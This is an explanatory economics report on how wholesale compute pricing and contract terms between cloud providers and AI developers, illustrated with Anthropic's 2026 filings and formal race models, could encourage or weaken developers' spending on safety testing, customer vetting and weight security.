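# Wholesale compute pricing and AI safety: when contracts between compute providers and AI developers can align their incentives

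## How computing capacity reaches AI developers

Compute is the processing power that firms use to train AI models and run them for customers. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed by the thousand in data centres. Many AI developers own few of these chips, so they rent capacity from a compute provider, such as a cloud company or a data-centre owner, at a wholesale price often set in dollars per chip per hour. The contract also sets how much capacity the developer must buy, for how long, what it may do with the chips and how either side can end the agreement. Developers cannot build or run large AI models without compute, so the provider may be able to influence their conduct. It could require certain precautions as a condition of a lower price, or of supplying capacity at all.

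### From chip maker to end user

The supply chain starts with chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, which set the price of the chips. A data-centre owner secures land, electricity and a building, and rents out the space or the finished computing capacity. A cloud company installs the chips, runs the software that divides them among customers, and sets the wholesale price. The developer uses this capacity to train a model, then sells access to the model, usually by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company that makes the Claude models, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens that a user sends and $20 per million that the model produces.

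Some firms operate at several points in the chain. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Nvidia rents capacity back from IREN, a data-centre company. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) identifies five roles for the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google: they rent compute to developers, sell developers' models, invest in developers, compete with them and use AI in their own services. Anthropic told prospective investors that its suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A provider that invests in a developer, rents it compute and competes with it gains through its shares and rental income when the developer does well, but may also gain from the developer's setbacks.

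Anthropic is the best-documented buyer, because it published its accounts in October 2026 before a stock-market listing. It owns little of the equipment it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Anthropic now gets some of its compute without going through cloud companies, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reported that partners find the sites and the power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. The party that sets the wholesale price therefore need not be a cloud company.

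### Raw capacity, resold capacity and resold models

The simplest sale is of raw capacity. For example, Google rents chips to Anthropic, which decides what to run on them. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amended prospectus put this commitment at about $121.3 billion. Anthropic has similar arrangements with Amazon and Microsoft, and a looser one with SpaceX that either side will soon be able to end with 90 days' notice.

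Cloud companies also rent from one another. Microsoft rents capacity from younger specialist clouds, often called neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Lambda and Nscale. It can use these machines itself or rent them to customers of Azure, its own cloud. *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (Blanco, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Microsoft was reducing the number of these suppliers in November 2026 in favour of its own infrastructure. When Microsoft resells capacity, the firm that owns the chips has no contract with the developer that uses them. To set conditions on that use, the owner needs a pass-down clause, which obliges Microsoft to impose the same conditions on its customers.

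In a third arrangement, the cloud company acts as a model provider, selling customers a finished model that its developer supplies. Meta, itself an AI developer, pays Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI models through Azure, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Meta is one of Microsoft's largest AI customers* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 through this channel and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* by the Chinese financial journalist 龙, which draws on a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters obtained.

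When a developer's model is sold through a cloud company, the contract determines who sets the final price. Anthropic regards itself as the seller, responsible for both price and service, and treats the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI regards Microsoft as the seller on Azure and books only its own cut, roughly 20 cents on the dollar, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). This difference affects who is responsible for the customer. A developer and a cloud company can also supply each other. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade, while Amazon sells Claude to businesses through Bedrock, its shop for AI models. Each company can therefore attach conditions to what it supplies.

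### How providers price capacity

Customers who want chips immediately, without committing to keep them, pay the on-demand rate. Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. The table compares the new rates with September market prices from the compute exchange Ornn, reported by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and with late-November market estimates from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

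| Nvidia chip | Ornn, early September | Nebius on-demand, from 1 October | EconoTimes estimate, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $4.50 | – |
| H200 | $4.56 | $5.40 | – |
| B200 | $6.75 | $8.50 | $9.52 |
| B300 | – | $9.50 | $10.85 |

All figures are dollars per chip-hour. The three columns come from different methods, so they do not show how a single price changed over time. Advertised rates also tend to overstate what customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53, while an index of transactions at neoclouds was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

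Large developers buy most of their capacity in other ways, such as reserved terms, under which the customer books chips for months or years and pays a lower rate. The discount for a longer commitment is steep. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by yearly revenue per megawatt of data-centre power. CoreWeave disclosed about $40 million for contracts of three to six months. IREN's recent three-year contracts bring in over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

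Under a take-or-pay commitment, the customer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has accepted such minimums with all three big clouds. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts them at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, payable as the suppliers deliver the capacity. The terms run into 2033 for Microsoft and Google and 2036 for Amazon. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end one of these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Until it reaches the minimum, Anthropic saves nothing by using less, so a test that occupies a thousand chips for a week adds nothing to the bill, though it keeps those chips from other work.

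Credits are balances that a customer can spend only on the issuer's services. Cloud companies give them to young firms to win their business, and a cloud company that invests in a developer can pay partly in credits instead of cash. Anthropic's suppliers also offer it conditional funding. Google has promised up to $20 billion in further financing, and Zinner reported that access to it depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. A supplier and a developer can therefore agree to tie very large sums to a measured result, in this case a commercial one.

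### What providers earn and what developers spend

A provider can offer a discount for safe conduct only if it has a margin to give up. Figures for margins on single contracts are hard to find, but Cape Fear Advisors also estimated the cost of building a megawatt of capacity at between $8.6 million and $11.4 million a year, spread over five years. A short-term contract at $40 million per megawatt a year brings in at least three and a half times that cost. IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft, at $9.7 million, falls within the range of the building cost, which excludes electricity, staff and interest. A provider with short contracts in a tight market could therefore afford a generous discount, but one that sold its capacity early at a low price would have almost no margin to give up.

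These estimates depend on how long the chips stay useful. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) puts their working life at one to three years, because they wear out under constant load and because newer chips do the same work for less. If that is right, spreading their cost over five years makes providers look more profitable than they are. Rental prices in 2026 suggest a longer life. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, yet its rental price on Ornn rose by 22% in the month to early September 2026, to $3.28. Much of that rise comes from a shortage of newer chips, and it may not last once the shortage ends.

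Compute is the largest single cost for AI developers. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), so compute made up about 56% of the total, or about 64% excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic spent about half of its compute budget, $5.0 billion, on short-term capacity, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals.

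At this scale, small changes in price matter. A 10% discount on that quarter's compute would have been worth about $990 million, well above Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic is only one developer, though, and it was growing unusually fast. It had also fixed the price of much of its capacity years ahead, so a provider that wanted to reward it with a lower price would have had to offer that price at signing or renegotiate the contract.

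### Safety-relevant usage

Most of what a developer does with rented chips has little effect on safety. For example, training a better translation model adds to a firm's compute bill but hardly changes the risk of serious harm. Safety-relevant usage means the uses of capacity that do change that risk. It depends on what the developer trains or serves, for whom, and with what testing and safeguards.

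Tests for dangerous capabilities are one example. Before releasing a model, a developer can run it many times on tasks such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen, to learn how much it would help an attacker. The tests use chips and skilled staff's time, and a bad result can delay the release. What the developer chooses to train also matters. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for progress dramatically accelerated by AI, as Rijo reported. Eight days later, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

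Developers also choose whom to serve. A developer can vet its customers and turn some away, and it can monitor for banned uses, such as automated hacking, and block them. Both cost revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of these breaches may have been harmless, but the figure gives an idea of what strict enforcement could cost.

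The developer's contracts with its customers add to the pressure. Many customers can leave with little or no notice, while the developer's compute bills stay fixed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). This gives the developer a reason to keep a questionable customer.

Safety also depends on keeping model weights secure. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting them requires stricter limits on which staff and machines can access the files, which may slow engineers down. Because the weights often sit on rented machines, the provider has to do part of this work. The developer and the provider therefore produce this part of safety together, and each may hope the other will pay for it.

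When an AI developer decides whether to run another test, refuse a customer or secure a server, it weighs the cost against what it stands to gain and leaves out much of the harm that would fall on others. A compute provider might shift that balance by charging less for careful conduct, structuring its fees so that the developer has more to lose from an accident, or refusing to renew the contract. The provider will do this only if it benefits from safer conduct. Even then, it has to find out what the developer does with the chips, and the developer may prefer to rent from a provider that does not check.

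## Double markups and the contracts that remove them

When a compute provider and a developer both have enough market power to charge more than their costs, each adds its own markup. This makes the final price higher, and their combined profit lower, than if one company owned both. Economists call this double marginalisation. Common contract terms such as fixed fees, price caps and minimum purchases can remove it, so a provider can change a developer's decisions without owning the developer. But these terms make a developer more careful only when poor safety costs one of the two firms money.

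### Two markups in one supply chain

Suppose one provider sells capacity to one developer, which turns each unit of capacity into one unit of AI service. If the developer offers Q units, customers will buy them all at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars each. Each unit costs the provider $20 to supply, and the developer's only cost is the wholesale price.

A single company that owned both firms would earn (100 − Q − 20) × Q, which is largest when Q is 40. It would sell 40 units at $60 each and earn $1,600.

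When the provider and developer are separate firms, the provider first sets a wholesale price, w. The developer then earns (100 − Q − w) × Q, which is largest when Q is (100 − w)/2. The provider anticipates this and chooses a w of $60, which maximises its own profit, (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2. The developer buys 20 units and sells them at $80. The provider earns $800 and the developer $400, so together they make $400 less than the single company would, and customers get half as much service at a higher price.

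The loss arises because the developer ignores how its price affects the provider. When the developer raises its price, it sells fewer units and considers only its own lost margin, although the provider also loses a $40 margin on each unit that goes unsold.

The idea is usually named after the American economist Joseph Spengler. In the mid-twentieth century, American courts were starting to treat mergers between suppliers and their customers as unlawful in themselves (Gabrielsen, Johansen and Shaffer, 2018). Spengler argued against this in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had made the underlying point in 1838 about the copper and zinc used in brass, and the engineer Charles Ellet made it in 1839 about canals and railways. Linnemer traces this history in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (2022) and notes that Spengler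 gave a numerical example but no formal proof.

The size of the loss depends on how the firms set their prices. In Cournot's version, both choose their markups simultaneously, which would give a final price of about $73 in the example instead of $80. The loss grows as the chain gets longer. By Linnemer's formula, if a chip maker with the $20 cost sold to a provider, which sold to a developer, and each set its price in turn, customers would pay $90 and buy only 10 units.

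Competition can remove a markup without a special contract. If many identical developers bought from the same provider, they would undercut one another until they were reselling capacity at the wholesale price. The provider could then charge $60, sell 40 units and keep the whole $1,600 profit. Something like this may be happening in the market for AI models. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, found that prices of foundation models (large general-purpose models) had fallen and that the lead in capabilities had changed repeatedly, while the markets for chips and cloud services remained concentrated. *Up the Stack*, an analysis of the AI industry's future structure, argues that competition will probably push the price of running models towards the cost of producing each token.

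The provider's markup also varies. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that it is large on short contracts and small or absent on some five-year ones. Double markups should therefore be largest when a developer rents on short contracts and serves customers who would find it hard to leave.

### Contracts that restore the joint profit

The two firms can recover the missing $400 in several ways. *The Economics of Vertical Restraints*, a survey by Rey and Vergé (2005), describes three that work equally well when both firms know the demand.

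Under a two-part tariff, the provider charges $20 per unit, exactly its cost, plus a fixed fee. The developer now faces the same cost per unit as the single company, so it also sells 40 units at $60. It earns $1,600 before the fee, which determines how the two firms split that amount. Any fee between $800 and $1,200 leaves both firms at least as well off as they were with two markups.

With a resale price cap, the provider forbids the developer to charge more than $60. Customers then want 40 units, and the developer supplies them as long as the wholesale price is below $60. With a minimum purchase, the provider requires the developer to pay for 40 units. Once it has paid, the developer earns the most by selling them all, so it lowers its price to $60. In both cases the wholesale price only determines how the firms split the profit, and any wholesale price between $40 and $50 is acceptable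 to both.

| Arrangement | Units sold | Final price | Provider's profit | Developer's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single company | 40 | $60 | – | – | $1,600 |
| Wholesale price of $60 only | 20 | $80 | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| $20 per unit plus a fee of $1,000 | 40 | $60 | $1,000 | $600 | $1,600 |
| $45 per unit, price cap of $60 | 40 | $60 | $1,000 | $600 | $1,600 |
| $45 per unit, minimum of 40 units | 40 | $60 | $1,000 | $600 | $1,600 |

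Real supply contracts contain many such terms, including quantity discounts, two-part pricing, minimum quantities and take-or-pay commitments (Iacobucci and Winter, 2014). Anthropic's take-or-pay commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft may already have removed part of the double markup on the capacity they cover.

A minimum purchase changes a developer's behaviour only if it exceeds what the developer would have bought anyway. At a wholesale price of $45, the developer in the example would buy 27.5 units, so a minimum of 25 would have no effect. Anthropic tops up its long contracts with more expensive short-term capacity. An extra unit of compute therefore costs it the short-term price, which is the price that matters when it decides whether to serve another customer.

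Shared ownership also reduces the double markup. If the provider in the example owned a quarter of the developer, it would lose some of its own money by overcharging, and its best wholesale price would fall from $60 to about $54. Full profit-sharing would remove the problem but is hard to arrange between independent firms. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, give the example of a firm that hides its profits by overpaying for supplies from another company that its owners control. A partner may know about this and still be unable to prove it in court. A merger gives the owner the power to block the purchase, but managers who no longer keep the gains from their ideas may try less hard to cut costs or improve quality.

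### Where these contracts fail

To set the right fixed fee, a provider has to know how much the developer can earn. Suppose half of all developers face the demand in the example, the other half face a weaker demand of P = 80 − Q, and the provider cannot tell them apart. At $20 per unit, the weaker developers would pay a fee of up to $900 and the stronger ones up to $1,600. A fee of $900 keeps them all as customers and earns the provider $900 from each. The provider can earn more by raising the unit price to $30 and cutting the fee to $625. Developers who sell more then pay more, and the provider's average profit rises to $925. But the higher unit price brings back part of the double markup, so average joint profit falls from $1,250 to $1,225.

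Private information can thus produce a double markup even when firms can use fixed fees. *Double Marginalization and Vertical Integration* (2021) reaches a similar result for firms that buy from suppliers. There the problem is worst when the buyer has all the bargaining power over quantities and prices, and disappears when the two sides have equal power.

Fixed payments also move risk onto the developer. Suppose demand drops to P = 70 − Q after the firms have signed. A developer that owes a $1,000 fee would lose $375. A developer committed to buying 40 units at $45 would owe $1,800 but could earn at most $1,225 from customers, so it would lose $575. Under the price cap, the wholesale price is also $45 but there is no minimum purchase, so the developer would buy less and make a profit of about $156.

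A risk-averse developer will want compensation for accepting a large fixed payment, or will refuse it. According to Rey and Vergé, control over the resale price works better than a two-part tariff when demand is uncertain, and the tariff works better when the reseller's costs are uncertain. Anthropic still accepted its large minimum payments, which suggests that it either was very confident in future demand or lacked alternatives when it signed.

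A provider that sells to two competing developers faces another difficulty. To earn the full $1,600, it should sell each of them 20 units for $1,200. But once the first developer has agreed, the provider and the second developer can gain by secretly trading 30 units instead of 20. The final price drops to $50, the provider and the second developer earn $100 more between them, and the first developer loses $200. Hart and Tirole showed that the first developer will foresee this and reject the original offer. The provider ends up selling about 27 units to each, at a final price of about $47, and joint profit falls to about $1,420.

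The provider could promise to supply only one of the two developers, but the favoured developer would have to check that the provider kept its word. Hart and Tirole point out that a buyer can rarely monitor its supplier's other shipments, and that outsiders can pass the goods on to the rival. Compute is no easier to track once cloud companies resell it. Safety conditions have the same problem. After one developer has accepted costly precautions, the provider could secretly waive them for a competitor in return for a higher fee.

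### Evidence from soft drinks

Economists have tested the theory mainly by checking how prices change when a supplier merges with its customer. If there was a double markup before the merger, the price should fall. *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (Luco and Marshall, 2020) studies American soft drinks. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo make concentrate and sell it to bottlers, which mix it with carbonated water and sell the drinks to shops. In 2009 and 2010, both companies bought some of their bottlers but not others. Many of these bottlers also produced Dr Pepper and other drinks for Dr Pepper Snapple Group, which remained independent.

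The mergers removed one markup on Coca-Cola and PepsiCo drinks and left both markups on Dr Pepper's. Luco and Marshall used about 49 million weekly price records from shops in 443 counties between 2007 and 2012. They compared how the price of the same product changed in areas where the bottler had merged and areas where it had not. Before the mergers, prices in both groups of areas had moved in parallel, which makes it more likely that the mergers caused the later differences.

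Dr Pepper's drinks became 1.5% more expensive where a merged bottler produced them. Prices of Coca-Cola and PepsiCo drinks showed no clear change in the full sample. In a narrower comparison, which left out areas where the mergers had also affected competing drinks, Coca-Cola's prices fell by 0.9% and PepsiCo's by 0.8%, while Dr Pepper's rose by 1.2%. Falls of the size seen for Coca-Cola and PepsiCo could fairly easily arise by chance (the p-values are 0.133 and 0.104). According to Microeconomic Insights' *Effects of vertical mergers on competition*, a summary of the study, Dr Pepper's prices went up from the quarter after the mergers, while those of Coca-Cola and PepsiCo began to fall only two years later.

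Dr Pepper's price rose for the same reason the other prices fell. A merged bottler earned more on each bottle of its owner's drink than before, so it gained by making the alternative more expensive. Cloud companies that sell models from several developers could have a similar incentive. For example, Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, and if it merged with one developer, it would have a reason to raise the price of the others' models. If the other developers were more careful, the merger would push customers towards the less careful one.

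These effects are much smaller than the drop from $80 to $60 in the example, which assumes two monopolies. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo compete with each other, and their contracts with bottlers may already have removed some of the double markup. Results from other industries are mixed. Luco and Marshall cite research that found mergers between cement and concrete makers lowered prices, and studies of pay television and wholesale petrol that found the opposite. They also cite two studies of manufacturers and retailers that found evidence of pricing more complex than a single price per unit. A compute provider's offer to remove a double markup might therefore be worth less than the textbook example suggests.

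### When a lower price does more harm

In the example, removing the double markup benefits the provider, the developer and their customers. The overall effect can change if the service harms anyone else. Suppose each unit sold causes $60 of harm to third parties, such as victims of fraud that some customers use the service to commit. Welfare is then the two firms' profits plus the customers' surplus (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid), minus the harm.

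| | 20 units at $80 | 40 units at $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint profit | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| Customers' surplus | $200 | $800 |
| Harm to third parties | −$1,200 | −$2,400 |
| Welfare | $200 | $0 |

A two-part tariff gives the firms $400 more and their customers $600 more, but it adds $1,200 of harm. Welfare therefore falls from $200 to zero, even though every firm and customer is better off. With these demand and cost figures, removing the double markup raises welfare if the harm is below $50 per unit and lowers it if the harm is greater.

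When the harm is $60, the double markup happens to produce the best level of sales. The final price of $80 equals the $20 cost of supply plus the harm, as if a government had taxed the service by the right amount. But a markup depends on what customers will pay, not on how much damage they do, so it raises the price of harmless translation as well as automated fraud. High compute prices are therefore a crude safety measure, and a provider has no reason to set them at the level that would protect third parties.

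### Safety effort and the limits of a single price

So far we have assumed that each unit causes a fixed amount of harm, but a developer can reduce that harm through safety work such as testing. How this work affects sales depends on whether customers value it.

Suppose a testing programme costs the developer $350 and makes the service more reliable, so that customers will pay $10 more for each unit and demand becomes P = 110 − Q. A single company would buy the programme, because its profit would rise by $425 before the programme's cost. A separate developer that pays a wholesale price of $60 would gain only $225, so it would refuse. The programme would also lead the developer to sell five more units, on which the provider would earn $200, but the developer does not count the provider's gain.

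The provider could encourage testing by lowering its price. The less the developer pays per unit, the more it earns from each extra sale, and at a wholesale price of $35 the testing programme would just pay for itself. But the provider would then earn about $563 instead of $800, so it prefers a high price, even though the model then goes untested. The provider is using one price to influence how much the developer sells and how much it tests, and also to secure its own share of the profit.

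Mathewson and Winter (1984), in *An Economic Theory of Vertical Restraints*, analysed this problem for shops that inform customers about a manufacturer's products. They identified three ways a shop's decisions affect others without affecting its own profit, showed that a uniform wholesale price does not correct them, and worked out the smallest sets of contract terms that do. In the simpler case of one supplier and one reseller, Rey and Vergé show that a two-part tariff is enough. When the developer pays only $20 per unit, it receives the whole $425 gain from testing and buys the programme. The $10 markup that returned earlier because of private information would reduce this gain to $375, which still covers the cost of this programme but might not cover a more expensive one.

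The three contracts in the table restored profit equally well, but they now have different effects. Under the $60 price cap and a wholesale price of $45, the developer cannot charge more for a better service. Testing would bring it ten more sales at a margin of $15 each, or $150, which is not enough for it to buy the testing programme. Rey and Vergé make the cap work by adding a required minimum level of service. Under a minimum purchase of 40 units, the developer has already committed to the capacity and could sell each unit for $10 more. It would gain $400, so it would buy the programme. Take-or-pay commitments can therefore encourage the kinds of safety that customers will pay for.

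*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds a similar link between unit prices and effort. It analyses a merger between an AI developer and a company that adapts the developer's model for its own use. Removing the licence fee between them makes adaptation more rewarding, so the company puts more work into it. But in the main version of the analysis, the merged firm has to use its own AI model, even if a newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt.

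Competition between developers can remove the second markup but also reduce the effort they put into their products. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) analyzes a model provider that serves two competing firms, which fine-tune its model (train it further on their own data). Lower prices reduce what these firms earn from a better product, so they invest less in quality. In this analysis, policies that intensify price competition help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive. Developers may also free-ride. If one pays for research that increases customers' trust in all AI services, its competitors benefit too, so each may wait for another to pay.

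### Who suffers from poor safety

The testing programme was worth buying because customers were willing to pay for it. Other precautions mainly protect the provider, or people who have no dealings with either firm. The developer has a different incentive to prevent each kind of loss, even though a single incident can cause all of them. If thieves copy a model's weights from a rented server, the developer's customers may lose confidential data, the provider may lose business because its security looks weak, and whoever runs the stolen model may target strangers.

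When poor safety hurts end customers, they pay less or leave, and the developer's revenue falls. A two-part tariff makes the developer bear all of this loss, so it chooses the effort that maximises joint profit. This works only if customers can judge what they are buying. Qian and colleagues note that buyers of AI products cannot easily anticipate how often a model will invent facts, and cite DoNotPay, which falsely advertised its product as able to replace a human lawyer. Even well-informed customers may not get the level of safety they want, because firms adjust quality to win over undecided buyers. Customers who would have bought anyway have little influence, however much they value safety.

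A two-part tariff fails when the developer's conduct harms the provider. Suppose weak security at the developer costs the provider an average of $500 in repairs and lost business, and better protection would cost the developer $350. Protection would leave the two firms $150 better off in total, but the developer pays the same fee with or without it, so it does not spend the $350. A higher price per unit would reduce the developer's sales without giving it any reason to improve security. The provider needs a charge that depends on the developer's conduct, such as a discount of between $350 and $500 for adequate protection, and some way to check that the developer has earned it.

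When the victims are third parties, the firms could write the same kind of contract, but neither has a reason to. Suppose a different programme also costs $350 and halves the harm from $60 to $30 per unit, in a way that customers do not notice. At 40 units it would prevent $1,200 of harm but reduce the firms' joint profit by $350, whichever of them paid. Even if a two-part tariff perfectly aligned their interests, they would agree to leave the programme out. If they did adopt it, welfare at 40 units would be $850, compared with the $200 that the double markup achieved by restricting sales. In this example, the firms will not contract for the most beneficial precaution unless something else makes them pay for the harm.

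The law can do this through liability. If the developer had to compensate victims at $60 per unit, and could afford to, removing the double markup would raise welfare again. A two-part tariff would increase the two firms' sales from 5 units to 10 and welfare from $87.50 to $150. The developer would also buy the programme if it saved more in compensation than it cost.

An AI accident could, however, cause more damage than the developer can pay for. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked when a seller should pay for harm that its buyers do to others. The seller should not be liable if the buyers can pay in full. In an earlier version of the paper, Hay and Spier wrote that when buyers cannot pay in full, holding only them responsible leads to too little care and too much activity. If all these buyers are alike, the best rule makes the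 seller pay whatever the buyer cannot. The rule works less well if the buyers who value the product most are also more, or less, likely to cause harm, because it then distorts how much is sold. Under this rule, a compute provider would pay part of the damage when a bankrupt developer could not. The provider would then lose money from the developer's carelessness, so it would have its own reason to offer a discount for precautions that protect third parties.

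## How the price of compute changes a developer's spending on safety

The testing programme in the earlier examples cost the developer $350, whatever the provider charged for capacity. In practice, developers run safety tests on the same rented chips that they use to train and serve models, so a higher wholesale price makes both safety work and capability work more expensive. A developer that buys less compute may build a less dangerous model, but it may also test that model less. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this trade-off to find when a higher price reduces the risk of disaster. The answer affects the case for two-part tariffs, because they lower the price per unit.

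### A race with two uses for compute

In the model, developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, which follow from two equations:

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Wholesale price of a unit of compute |
| Xp, Xs | Units of compute the developer uses for performance and for safety |
| p, s | Performance and safety it achieves |
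| B, A | Its productivity in turning compute into performance and into safety |
| β, α | How strongly performance and safety respond to more compute |
| θ | How much harder safety becomes as performance improves |
| q | The developer's chance of winning the prize |
| σ | The chance that no disaster happens |
| d | The developer's own loss if a disaster happens |

With β = 0.5, a developer has to quadruple its compute to double its performance. With θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer does more safety work. A negative θ would mean better systems are also safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest something like this might happen with self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that was not both capable and safe.

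The best performer is the most likely to win, but not certain to. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance, so one with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. Safety is measured as odds: a developer with s = 4 has a probability of s/(1 + s), or 80%, of not causing a disaster. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause one, and σ is the product of these probabilities. In the alternative version, only the winner can. After a disaster nobody receives the prize, and each developer loses d. In the main version, the developer therefore maximises

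u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp).

A developer that improves its performance gains at its rivals' expense, so when all developers do it, none gains. Safety work protects every developer's chance at the prize, but the one doing it pays the whole cost. Both effects push developers towards too much performance and too little safety, even before counting harm to people outside the race, which u does not include.

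### Why a higher price can help or hurt

Putting the first equation into the second gives safety in terms of compute alone:

s = (A/B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ).

If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, it multiplies its safety by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5. When θ = 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies safety by about 0.84, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. When θ = 0.5, the same doubling multiplies safety by about 1.19.

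A higher price leads developers to buy less compute. If they keep the same split, safety rises when α − θβ is negative. Among identical developers, a higher price therefore makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β, which is Claim 1 of the paper. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the equations give the version stated here.

Developers could also respond to a higher price by changing the split. When two identical developers each make their best choice, their spending on safety and on performance is

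r · Xs = α · σ · (½ + d)/(1 + s)

r · Xp = β · σ · [¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)].

The price does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation. If the price doubled and safety stayed at its old level, each developer would spend as much money as before on each use, and so buy half as much compute for each. Halving both amounts leaves s unchanged only if θ = α/β. If θ is higher, the same spending now produces more safety than before, and the developers settle at a higher s. If θ is lower, they settle at a lower s. This reasoning holds whenever α is at most ½ and θ is not negative.

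The table shows the outcome for two developers with A = 10, B = 1, d = 1 and α = β = 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1.

| θ | Chance of disaster, r = 1 | Chance of disaster, r = 2 | Safety's share of compute, r = 1 | Safety's share of compute, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.8% | 29.3% | 61% | 65% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 52% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 10.1% | 40% | 37% |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because performance is below 1 in this example and a higher θ therefore makes safety easier to achieve from the start.

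Doubling the price cuts the developers' compute by about half but changes the chance of disaster by less than three percentage points. When θ = 1.5, the higher price makes the developers safer even though they devote a smaller share of their compute to safety, because further safety work is worth less to a developer that is already safer. A provider that judged its pricing by this share would wrongly conclude that the price rise had done harm.

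### Charging developers different prices

Providers already charge different developers different prices through negotiated contracts and credits. Jensen and colleagues used the model to ask which developer should get a discount, assuming the discount comes without conditions.

Claim 2 is that a large enough discount for one developer can make disaster as unlikely as one likes, provided that developers lose something in a disaster (d > 0). But smaller discounts can increase the risk. To illustrate, we can return to the example with θ = 1.5, keeping one developer's price at 1 and lowering the other's.

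| Price for the favoured developer | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 10.6% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 8.3% |

The favoured developer buys more performance as well as more safety when it gets compute at half price, and if θ is high, the extra performance does more damage than the safety work prevents. As the price it pays for compute approaches zero, its rival can hardly compete. More performance would then add little to the favoured developer's chance of winning, so it can use the cheap compute to make its system safer.

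In this example, the discount has to be close to 90% before it helps, and a provider could hardly afford that. Even on CoreWeave's short contracts, a 90% discount would leave about $4 million per megawatt a year, less than half of Cape Fear Advisors' lowest estimate of the building cost.

Claim 3 compares discounts for two developers, one of which is better at turning compute into performance (a higher B). If θ is high, a discount for this stronger developer is better for safety than the same discount for the weaker one, because it widens the gap between them and relieves the pressure on the leader to cut corners. A discount for the weaker developer would narrow the gap and intensify the race. If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, the discount for the weaker developer is better. Both are then willing to invest in safety, and the main danger is that the weaker one falls so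 far behind that it starts to cut corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the discount for the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

Jensen and colleagues illustrated this with an example in which one developer was twice as productive as the other and the discount was 50%. At the highest values of θ, the safest policy was to give neither developer a discount. At somewhat lower values, it was safest to give a discount only to the more productive developer.

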